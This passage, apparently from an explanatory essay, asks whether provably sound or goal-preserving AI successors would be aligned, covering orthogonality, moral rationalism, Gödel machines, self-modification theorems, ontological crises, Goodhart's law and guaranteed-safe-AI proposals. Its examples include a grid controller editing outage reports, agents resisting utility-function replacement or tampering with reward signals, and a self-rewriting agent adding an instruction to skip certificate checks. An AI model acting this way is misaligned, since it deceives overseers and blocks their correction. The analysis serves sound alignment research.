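The thesis fits well with another of Hume's views, that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If that's right, even a true belief that killing is wrong wouldn't stop an agent that had no desire to avoid wrongdoing. But the thesis could be true even if Hume is wrong about this. Beliefs might motivate an agent but be outweighed by a stronger desire, or a highly intelligent agent might never acquire the beliefs that motivate. Bostrom adds that a machine's design might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

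In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues for a narrower version of the thesis, partly by appealing to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI finds the actions likely to earn the most reward, whatever its designers have chosen to reward. Changing the reward changes what AIXI does without making it worse at learning or planning.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, but people sometimes use it as if it were about what is likely. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* reasonably objects that this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI, and Bostrom doesn't claim that it would be easy to give a machine whatever goal you like. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that soundness guarantees good goals, and B is one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also states the thesis modestly, saying that training a very capable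 system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, including the objective moral good.

Others object that the thesis separates intelligence from values when the two develop together. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that treating them as independent is convenient for mathematics but unrealistic as biology and psychology. This may well be true of animals. But Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that developers train most advanced AI systems partly by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn as much reward as it can, and that they can choose almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have become very good at collecting points in ways that make no sense as play, such as circling forever. Dung leaves open whether an equally wide range of rewards could produce a system that is good at everything.

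### Consistent preferences can point either way

Good reasoning tends to remove contradictions, so it might improve an agent's goals by making its preferences more consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea might pay a little for each swap and end up with their original drink and less money.

The standard account of consistent preferences comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between gambles, and it has four conditions:

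- The agent can compare any two gambles.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- If it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.
- Mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third gamble doesn't change which one it prefers.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some utility function u represents them, meaning that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Multiplying u by 2 or adding 3 to it leaves the preferences unchanged. Multiplying it by −1 reverses every preference, and the reversed preferences also meet all four conditions.

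Here are three outcomes for the hospital, with a utility function and its negative:

| Outcome | u | −u |
|---|---|---|
| Full power | 10 | −10 |
| Reduced power | 6 | −6 |
| No power | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the controller can either guarantee reduced power or take a gamble with equal chances of full power and no power. Under u, the guarantee is worth 6 and the gamble is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the controller chooses the guarantee. Under −u, the guarantee is worth −6 and the gamble is worth −5, so it gambles. If it could switch off the hospital's power, it would do that instead, because 0 is the highest value that −u assigns.

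The two controllers are equally consistent. If the chance of full power in the gamble rose to 60%, each would be indifferent between the gamble and the guarantee. Neither would pay for a series of trades that left it where it started, as the person with the drinks did, and both would pass a test that checked only for inconsistency. Researchers have measured how consistent language models' preferences are, but even a perfect score would not show the sign of a model's utility function.

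### Would a fully rational agent be good?

Moral rationalists would object that consistency in this sense is only a minimal kind of rationality. They hold that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so a fully rational agent would recognise them. Their arguments for this differ widely.

Immanuel Kant argued that a rational agent must act only on principles that it could will everyone to follow. A liar fails this test, because lies work only if people generally tell the truth. The test rules out more than the four conditions above, but it isn't clear that it rules out B. B could will that every agent try to produce registers with a product of 15, and the policy wouldn't defeat itself if everyone adopted it.

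Christine Korsgaard, a modern Kantian, starts from what acting for reasons requires. In her view, people who choose their ends must value their own capacity to choose, and they can't consistently do so without valuing the same capacity in others. Critics have doubted that valuing the capacity in oneself requires valuing it in others. An artificial agent might also not accept the starting point, since B could value its ability to choose only as a means of getting a product of 15.

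Michael Smith holds that what you ought to do depends on what you would want yourself to do if you were fully rational, with no false beliefs and a coherent set of desires. He expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires about what to do in given circumstances. If they don't, there may be no single answer about what people ought to do. The controllers with u and −u show that formal consistency won't produce this convergence. Smith means more than formal consistency by coherence, but then he needs to explain why coherence in his sense would lead those two controllers to the same desires.

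Derek Parfit thought that some desires are irrational even if they don't conflict with any others. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain normally, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Something seems wrong with him, and Bostrom doesn't deny it, but he replies that the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning. The man might lack a sensitivity to reasons that full rationality requires and still be just as capable of getting what he wants.

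Bostrom's reply seems right about capability, and it also applies to soundness. A proof that a successor reasons soundly doesn't establish that it is fully rational in Kant's, Korsgaard's, Smith's or Parfit's sense. A sound successor might never consider a moral question. Even if moral rationalism is true, the engineers would still need evidence that the successor is fully rational in one of these senses.

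*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if there are objective moral values, an AI that is a genuine moral agent would follow them whether or not its designers wanted it to. Such an AI might not be aligned, because objective morality could demand something that the people concerned don't want. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, remark that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse that conclusion.

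### Knowing what is right and being moved by it

Müller and Cannon object more directly to the orthogonality thesis. They argue that people who fear superintelligent AI use "intelligence" in two senses. They find the thesis plausible for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. But they argue that an AI that could escape human control would need general intelligence like ours, and people with general intelligence can think about whether their goals are good.

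Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++, that vastly outperforms today's systems. People who believe in the danger suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and even conclude that it should kill everybody to improve its chances, but that it would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can consider its power supply couldn't also consider whether to play.

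*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) defends the standard argument against Müller and Cannon. Dung gives the best reply, which is that AlphaGo+++'s insights need not be limited. The program could have every one of these insights, and write excellent papers on ethics, without wanting to act on those insights.

For example, suppose that successor B considers changing the 15 in its goal to a 12, and that its action condition covers changes to its own program. B can make the change only after proving that doing so would lead to a sum of 8 and a product of 15. It can't prove this, because with the new goal it would write 2 and 6. B might also prove, from some moral axiom, that 12 is a better goal than 15. It still couldn't make the change on that basis, because its action condition doesn't mention better goals.

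Müller and Cannon anticipate this kind of reply and question whether moral insight is really possible without moral motivation. They point out that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Dung answers that people don't reason themselves out of basic drives such as the need for air, and that an AI's final goal may be more like one of those. Training may also fix a system's goals through a process that has little to do with its reasoning, which doesn't happen in humans.

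According to strong moral internalism, a view in ethics, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Häggström described in 2018 how this could make a superintelligence moral. If there are objective, knowable moral truths, a superintelligence would presumably know them, and if strong internalism is also true, it would be motivated to act on them.

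Many specialists accept each of the main premises. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker version of the view, in which the motivation appears only in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or can be defeated by other desires.

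Dung accepts strong internalism for the sake of argument but denies that it helps. Amoralists understand morality well enough to give others good advice but feel no pull to follow it themselves, and psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists accept that such people exist but say that an amoralist who declares "killing is wrong" isn't making a genuine moral judgment. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting."

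A committed rationalist could answer that a superintelligence that can't make genuine moral judgments lacks some knowledge, and so isn't superintelligent. But Bostrom's account of intelligence allows for this gap as long as it doesn't impair the machine's predictions and plans, so the rationalist needs evidence that it would. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested something close to this, partly because psychopaths have cognitive deficits. He thinks that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. If he's right, highly capable systems might tend to acquire moral abilities, though this is far from guaranteed. Dung would add that a system could have these abilities without being motivated to act morally.

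Current language models already seem to have much of the moral knowledge. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that a model, when asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up research, refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it can recognise the relevant reasons, and some evidence about how it would behave. It is weaker evidence about the model's motives, since a system with bad goals could have a reason to lie, as B did.

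### When a system reasons about its own goals

Successor B can't reason its way to a different goal because the goal is a formula in its program and every action has to serve it. Bostrom argues that agents generally have a reason to protect their final goals, since they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later. But he allows exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it in a deal, or it might already have the final goal of becoming compassionate. He observes that people often let their goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are.

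Language models may be closer to people than to B in this respect, because nobody wrote a goal into them as a formula. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the models behaved in ways their developers liked, and neither the developers nor the models can simply look up which goals resulted, if any.

A capable assistant also has to think about goals to do its job. It breaks a request into smaller tasks, checks that each still serves the purpose, and works out what the user wanted. Training builds these skills. An assistant that is good at asking what a task is for could naturally go on to ask why it follows users' requests, though training might discourage that question.

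An AI might revise its understanding of its goals through reasoning, even if nothing deeper in it changed. It's hard to say how much this would affect its behaviour. People can't reason away their thirst, but hunger strikers refuse food, sometimes until they die, because of a conclusion they have reached about what matters. An AI's trained habits might resist reflection as thirst does, or they might give way to it.

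Suppose developers trained the grid controller by rewarding it for low outage figures. When it considers why they did so, it might realise that the figures mattered because people depend on electricity. It would then start protecting a small clinic whose power cuts never appear in the statistics, which the engineers would welcome. Or it might notice that its training rewarded low figures whether or not they were accurate, decide that it really cares about low figures, and begin editing the reports. It could reach either conclusion without believing anything false about its training or the grid.

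## If a system provably keeps its goals, is its successor aligned?

A grid controller that rethinks its own goals might end up protecting the small clinic or editing the outage reports. To rule out the second result, engineers could ask for a proof that each version of the controller will keep the previous version's goals. This property, goal preservation, is closer to what they care about than sound reasoning is. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling agents have a form of it, since each generation must prove that the next will achieve the goal G. Other theorems establish it for agents with utility functions.

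### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The machine starts with two pieces of software. One interacts with the outside world and may be mediocre. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the machine's hardware, initial program, environment and utility function. A typical utility function is the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life.

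The searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep running the present program)

When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program may then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that the machine won't accept the first small improvement if that means missing a better one. Running the present program includes searching for other replacements, so the right-hand side already counts whatever the search would find later. Suppose the machine's expected total reward is 50 if it never rewrites itself, and it finds a rewrite worth 60. If another hour of searching would turn up a rewrite worth 70, the right-hand side is about 70 and the target theorem is false.

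Schmidhuber assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but consistency isn't enough. A machine with a consistent but unsound theory, such as Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", could prove a false target theorem and make a harmful rewrite. So the machine's theory must be sound, at least for target theorems, and this is one way sound reasoning helps protect a goal.

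The machine may even change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one. A simpler function that led to the same choices in less time might qualify.

The machine need not preserve its reasoning in the same way. Schmidhuber points out that in some dull environments it would earn the most reward by repeating one action forever, as fast as possible, so it might delete its proof searcher to save time. The resulting program would serve the original utility function very well, but it would be sound only trivially, because it would never prove anything.

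The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrites. The machine has to ignore improvements that it can't prove useful, and the Löbian obstacle suggests that these could include many versions of itself that also act on proofs. This doesn't worry Schmidhuber, because he thinks humans can't do much either without a proof that a rewrite is useful.

But people can also try the rewrite and see how it performs. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, find that practical self-improving systems have replaced proof with statistical estimates or benchmark scores. One of them, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but depends on external benchmarks. A system that accepts changes this way has no guarantee of preserving anything. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites a 2022 study of reward hacking,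 which found that a capable enough system can usually exploit a score used as a proxy for the real aim.

### Which agents have a reason to keep their goals?

A Gödel machine protects its utility function because its designers required every rewrite to be judged by that function. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, much as Bostrom did later, that intelligent systems would tend to protect their goals without such a requirement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent.

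At every step in this model, an agent acts on the world and chooses the policy or the utility function that it will use at the next step. A policy is a rule that picks an action given everything the agent has done and observed so far. The agent can make any change to itself at any time. This exaggerates what a real system could do, which makes a result that the agent won't damage itself more reassuring.

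In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. The question is whether it would type that command.

To put numbers on this, suppose that the agent discounts the future by a factor γ = 0.9, so a reward one step away counts 0.9 times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps away counts 0.81 times as much, and so on. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the agent plays properly it earns 0.6 per step on average, which is worth 6. If it changes its utility function it will have no reason to play well, and it will earn 0.1 per step, which is worth 1. Leaving aside the step on which it types the command, the three kinds of agent compare their options like this:

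| Agent | How it judges the future | Keep the function | Change it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will go on playing as it does now | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present function, predicting correctly how it will play | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent is the most worrying. Once it has given itself a perfect score, its only remaining goal might be to survive and keep that score, and it could be hard to stop. The ignorant agent has no incentive either to change itself or to avoid changing, so it might wreck its own program by accident.

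Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent is safe in the sense that if its first policy is the best one according to its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions according to that function. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent has chosen the best actions so far and is considering a new policy that, by the original function, would do worse than its first policy after some possible observation. The first policy would do at least as well after every other observation, and the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so the new policy has a lower expected utility and the agent won't adopt it.

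The theorem protects the utility function but not the information that goes into it. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might tamper with the chess program to make it report a win after every move.

### When one version of an agent trusts another

Demski and colleagues define trust between agents: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. Trust is relative to a set of possible modifications, and the two agents can be the same system at different times. A set of properties tiles if the system at earlier times trusts itself at later times, where the possible modifications include some that would remove those properties.

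An agent can distrust its later self even when both have the same goal. Suppose a being that predicts the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the being gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After the coin lands heads, paying is a pure loss. An agent that decides afresh after seeing the coin will refuse, so its earlier self would have wanted to modify it, even though both selves want as much money as possible.

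Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict. An agent that follows it does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made any observations. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent considers every possible policy, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible observation, and adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

Some policies include actions that modify the agent. For example, a robot's policy might be to solder a chip into itself on Monday that will force it to turn left on Tuesday. Under another policy, the robot only pretends to solder on Monday and then chooses to turn left on Tuesday. Demski and colleagues call this second policy the effective version of the first. It produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. They write eff(π) for the effective version of a policy π.

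Their first theorem needs an assumption called Policy Fairness:

If eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then π₁ and π₂ have the same expected utility.

The assumption is that the world responds to what the agent does, not to how the agent produces that behaviour. A robot, for example, earns nothing extra just for having a new chip. Some assumption like this seems necessary, because otherwise the environment could penalize any agent that stayed the same.

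Under Policy Fairness, an agent that follows UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy (Theorem 1). For any self-modifying policy π, the effective version eff(π) contains no self-modification, so eff(π) is its own effective version. Since π and eff(π) have the same effective version, they have the same expected utility by Policy Fairness. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative that doesn't modify the agent.

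Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. A single calculation has already settled every action, so the later agent never makes a decision that the earlier one has to trust. The result also conflicts with the Vingean principle, since the earlier agent knows exactly what the later one will do.

Theorem 2 covers UDT 1.0, in which the agent chooses one action at a time and may be unsure what it will choose on other occasions. This uncertainty can lead it to a worse outcome. Suppose you ask the agent to press a red or a green button, erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is the second round, and ask again. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red in the other round, it will press red in this one. The agent could then have a reason to modify itself to press green.

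Theorem 2 excludes these cases with a second assumption, Policy Coordination. If a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's actual policy, the agent must also rate each action in that policy at least as highly as the corresponding action in its actual policy. Under both assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of the agent's policy is as good as the policy itself, so by Policy Coordination the agent rates each action in the effective version at least as highly as the action it actually takes.

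So Theorem 2 adds an agent that makes separate decisions at separate times, but it relies on what Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good. A third theorem drops Policy Coordination and lets the agent know its decision rule without knowing which actions the rule will produce. But the theorem allows each modification to change only one other action, and it requires the agent to estimate the value of its future choices about as well as if it knew them. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They describe all these results as "mathematical sketches".

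### The theorems work for any goal

None of these proofs depends on what the agent wants. Schmidhuber states his theorem for "any formalizable utility function". Everitt and colleagues require only that the utility function give each step a number from 0 to 1 and ignore self-modifications. Demski and colleagues never say what the agent's utility measures. If the utility function gave its highest score to a citywide blackout, each proof would still hold.

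Suppose the grid controller's utility function rewards low *reported* outages, and the controller edits the reports. A preservation theorem could guarantee that its successors will have the same utility function. If each generation is more capable than the last, it will probably also be better at editing the reports. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the general problem, writing that their guarantee is "of little consolation" if the agent's utility function was bad to begin with.

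Goal preservation might even make things worse. If the engineers discover the false reports and try to install a better utility function, a realistic agent will judge the change by the function it has now, see it as a mistake, and resist it. Designers who planned to let the utility function improve as the agent learned more about people could face the same problem, because a realistic agent might prefer to stop learning and keep the function it started with.

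*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a possible remedy. It takes any goal that places no value on its own preservation and constructs a version under which the AI accepts updates. This construction also doesn't depend on the goal being good, so it would work on the goal of causing blackouts, but the engineers could at least replace that goal once they noticed it.

Something similar can happen without any proofs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one AI agent rewrites another agent and also its own method of rewriting. Roesner and Kohno gave the system a contaminated benchmark whose tasks used self-signed security certificates. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited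 the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. The example shows that reliable inheritance can be the problem, although an instruction to skip a check isn't a utility function.

Demski and colleagues separate two uses of theorems about trust. When one AI system trusts another, the theorem helps to preserve properties that somebody already wants. When a human has to decide whether to trust an AI system, the theorem is supposed to help the human work out which properties to want. They ask, roughly, whether people who built AI systems according to some proposal would have cause to wish they had built them differently.

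Theorem 1 can't establish whether the successor is aligned, because it assumes that whoever judges the policy and whoever carries it out share the same utility function and initial beliefs. Suppose the controller's favourite policy scores 10 on the controller's utility function and −6 on the engineers'. The controller has no reason to modify a successor that follows this policy, but the engineers have a strong reason to. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski has since turned to a model of when one of two separate reasoners should trust the other. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other represents progress in AI.

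### How small mistakes can grow

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent always finds the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examine what happens if the agent only finds actions that are close to the best.

Their nearly rational agent chooses a course whose total expected utility, as judged at the first step, is within a small amount ε of the best possible. With γ = 0.9, the best possible total is 10, and we can set ε to 0.1. Suppose the agent has two buttons, one that earns a utility of 1 at each step and one that earns nothing. The agent rewrites itself at every step, and it has set up a series of rewrites that will have it press the good button for 44 steps and the useless one forever after.

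At the first step, discounting makes everything after step 44 worth only about 0.097, so the agent meets the standard. But at step 45 it could still earn future rewards worth 10, and it will get 0.

More generally, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ from the point of view of the first step. If the agent's first choice can waste at most ε, then γᵗ⁻¹ × δ is at most ε, and the loss at step t can be as large as

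ε / γᵗ⁻¹

until it reaches 1/(1 − γ), which is everything there is to lose. With the numbers above, the limit on the loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.29 at step 11, about 1 at step 23, and the full 10 by step 45. An agent that couldn't modify itself, and that met the same standard at every step, would never fall more than 0.1 short. Self-modification is dangerous here because the first version judges all its successors by what their mistakes cost *today*, and the successors don't have to meet the standard again.

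Someone who cared about the future as little as the agent does would have lost only 0.1. But designers often introduce discounting just to make the calculations manageable, and they may care about step 45 as much as step 1.

Tětek and colleagues also studied perfect optimisers with three other faults: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, and too much impatience. The losses from these faults don't grow over time. For example, if the utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, the agent loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this limit is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1. A perfect optimiser won't adopt a successor that does worse by the optimiser's current utility function, so that function stays about as wrong as it was at the start, whether the error is small or large.

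These are worst cases rather than forecasts. Tětek and colleagues stress that such agents won't necessarily perform this badly, and the agent with the two buttons is contrived, since nothing pushes it towards the useless one. Their model also lets the agent modify itself without limit and gives human operators no way to correct it. Still, the result means that Everitt and colleagues' theorem can't safely be applied to agents that are only almost perfectly rational, and no real system will be perfectly rational.

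### When a goal's terms lose their meaning

A perfect optimiser could have a different problem if it learns that the world doesn't contain the things its goal is about. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the collection of objects and states in its model of the world. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its utility function defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case it can't use the old definition to score anything.

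Suppose an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its utility function assigns 1 to the rightmost location and 0 to the other three. If the agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations, it must somehow convert its utility function from four entries to five.

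De Blanc proposes matching each location in the new model with one or more in the old one, so that each model can stand in for the other as accurately as possible. If we translate a new location into the old model, use that model to predict the effect of moving right, and translate the answer back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see. The second column of this table shows the best match found by a simple computer search. The third column gives the resulting utilities for the agent's goal, and the fourth uses the same match to give utilities for a different goal, staying in the left half of the corridor.

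| New location | Matching old location | "Stand at the right end" | "Stay in the left half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the middle location gets a utility of about 0.5. The programmers never decided whether the middle counts as part of the left half, because the corridor they had in mind had no middle location.

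Even the first answer depends on what the programmers wanted. "The right end" and "three steps from the left end" are the same place in a corridor with four locations, but different places in a corridor with five. If the programmers chose the right end because they thought there was a socket three steps along, the agent should now stop at location 4. We can't work this out from the old utility function, because it only attached a number to a location that fitted both descriptions. A proof that the agent will preserve its utility function over the four old locations would still be valid, but no one could use it to predict where the agent will stand in the new corridor.

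One way to avoid the crisis is to define utility in terms of the agent's observations, which stay the same when its model changes. Everitt and colleagues define utility over histories of actions and observations, and Schmidhuber's main example adds up rewards that arrive as inputs, so their theorems don't have to account for ontological crises. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. An agent's builders usually care about its effects on the world, and any signal it receives is only a proxy that it may learn to manipulate, as with the chess program that reports a win after every move.

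He admits that his own method is ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and it becomes impractical to compute for large ones. *Natural Latents* (2025) takes a more general approach, giving conditions that guarantee a concept in an old theory will have a counterpart in a new one. Roughly, the concept must account for everything that connects two parts of the world, and either part alone must be enough to work it out. The temperature of a well-stirred tank of water might qualify. You can measure it at either end, and once you know it, you learn almost nothing more about one end from a reading at the other. An agent with the goal of keeping the tank warm might therefore keep that goal when its theory of physics changes.

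"No hospital loses power this winter" looks harder to translate. The grid controller's first model might treat a hospital as a building at the end of a supply line. Its successor's better model might also include backup generators, batteries, and patients who rely on ventilators at home. The formula the engineers wrote for the first model doesn't specify whether a hospital has lost power if its supply line fails and its generator starts, or whether a bedroom with a ventilator counts as part of a hospital. The engineers could answer both questions themselves.

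## Can "aligned" be stated precisely enough to be proved?

The engineers could decide that a hospital running on its generator hasn't lost power and add a clause to the formula, then add another for the bedroom with the ventilator. But each clause settles only a case that somebody thought of. A proof about a successor's goals needs a specification, a precise statement of what the successor must do, and the specification must also be right about the cases nobody thought of.

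Soundness is easier to state precisely than alignment, because logicians agree on what it means for a theory to prove only true statements, while no definition of "aligned" is as widely accepted.

### What people can't write down

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that builds a more intelligent successor to help with its goals. The successor might be malicious, and they think a more basic problem is that "we don't even know what it means not to be." An agent that can't write out exactly what it wants will struggle to guarantee that its successor will help.

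They compare the successor's position to that of an adult trying to help a toddler. The toddler may want things that make no sense, and you can make it seem to want almost anything by choosing how you ask. A much smarter successor might find its designers about as confusing.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification needs a very detailed model of the world. We could instead require the chatbot never to give advice that it *believes* to be harmful, but then we have to find a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. For example, they may disagree about whether the grid controller harms a family if it cuts off their heating for an hour to keep a hospital running.

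Reward learning tries to infer a specification from people's choices, assuming that they choose as if they were maximising some reward function. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most sources of data can't single out one function, even with infinite data. Suppose the engineers restore the hospital's power before the shopping centre's after every storm. They might be protecting patients or avoiding lawsuits, or the hospital might just come first on their list. The controller couldn't work out which reason was right even after observing a thousand more storms like these.

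Instead of listing what people want, the engineers could also tell the successor to satisfy people's preferences, whatever they are. *Embedded Agency* describes how this could go wrong if there were a drug that made people want nothing except more of the drug. The successor could hand it out and then satisfy everyone easily. The specification would have to define which ways of changing people's preferences are bad and rule them out, while still allowing ordinary ones, such as giving people accurate information.

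### How optimisation widens a small error

An imperfect specification might still be good enough if small errors in it had small effects. Goodhart's law is the main reason to doubt that they would. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. For AI systems, the worry is that a search for the highest-scoring option will tend to find one whose score is too high.

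Suppose the grid controller generates 1,000 plans for the winter, and a formula scores each one by how well it keeps hospitals supplied. The formula scores 999 plans correctly but scores the other 100 points too high, because that plan cancels the hospitals' supply contracts and the formula counts only customers with contracts. The formula's average error is only 100/1,000 = 0.1 points, but the mistake puts this plan at the top of the ranking.

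| How the controller chooses | Chance of the overrated plan | Expected overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 plans | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| At random from the 100 with the highest scores | 1% | 1 |
| At random from the 10 with the highest scores | 10% | 10 |
| The plan with the highest score | 100% | 100 |

The formula is equally accurate in every row, and only the strength of the selection changes. An engineer who tested the formula on 50 randomly chosen plans would have a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong.

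The middle rows show a *quantilizer*, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options. If the average error over the whole set is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.1 and f = 0.01, that limit is 10, as in the third row. This guarantee doesn't require anyone to know where the error is, but *Embedded Agency* notes that someone still has to supply the trusted set and estimate c. If a quantilizer is going to build a successor, another serious drawback is that it has no special reason to make that successor a quantilizer.

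Measures can fail in other ways. If you pick a basketball team by height alone, it will probably play worse than you'd expect from its height. You can't make it rain by carrying an umbrella, even though people carry umbrellas more often when it rains. And once other agents know a measure matters, some may manipulate it.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues make the most developed proposal for proving properties of AI systems despite these problems. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability that it fails to.

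For the grid, the world model would cover power stations, cables, weather and customers. The specification might be that the chance of any hospital losing power this winter is below one in a thousand. The verifier would then have to show that the controller's plans meet this specification.

Each component can be more or less ambitious. A specification might be a panel of people judging the system's behaviour by intuition, or handwritten rules for a few limited properties. At the highest level, it "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts." World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can interpret to a description formally verified against the laws of physics. The weakest verifiers only run informal tests, and the strongest produce a proof short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs one of the top three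 of their eleven verifier levels, all of which give some definite limit on what could have gone wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly address Goodhart's law by requiring that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. For example, the grid's operators could accept any plan that scores at least 50 instead of looking for the highest-scoring one. If the controller chose among the acceptable plans at random, it would rarely choose the overrated one. But a controller whose goal was to make the hospitals fail could search for exactly that plan, and the gate would accept it.

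The guarantee also has to allow for a mistaken world model. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. If a plan is provably safe for n steps according to the model, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A 90-day winter has 2,160 hours. If the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong in any hour, the guarantee for the whole winter is only 0.9999²¹⁶⁰, or about 81%.

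People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the verifier could prove that the system is safe for every behaviour in some set, such as every pattern of demand that the city's cables can carry, rather than predict what people will do. This makes the guarantee more trustworthy but harder to get, since fewer plans are safe for every behaviour in a larger set.

If the verifier shows that the AI system's outputs meet the specification, nobody has to understand how the system works. That's attractive if a successor may have bad goals, but the guarantee covers the successor's effects, not its goals. A controller whose goal was to black out the city would pass if every plan it could get approved kept the lights on. That might be enough for the engineers, but it wouldn't prove that the controller was aligned.

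### Where the proposal stands, and its critics

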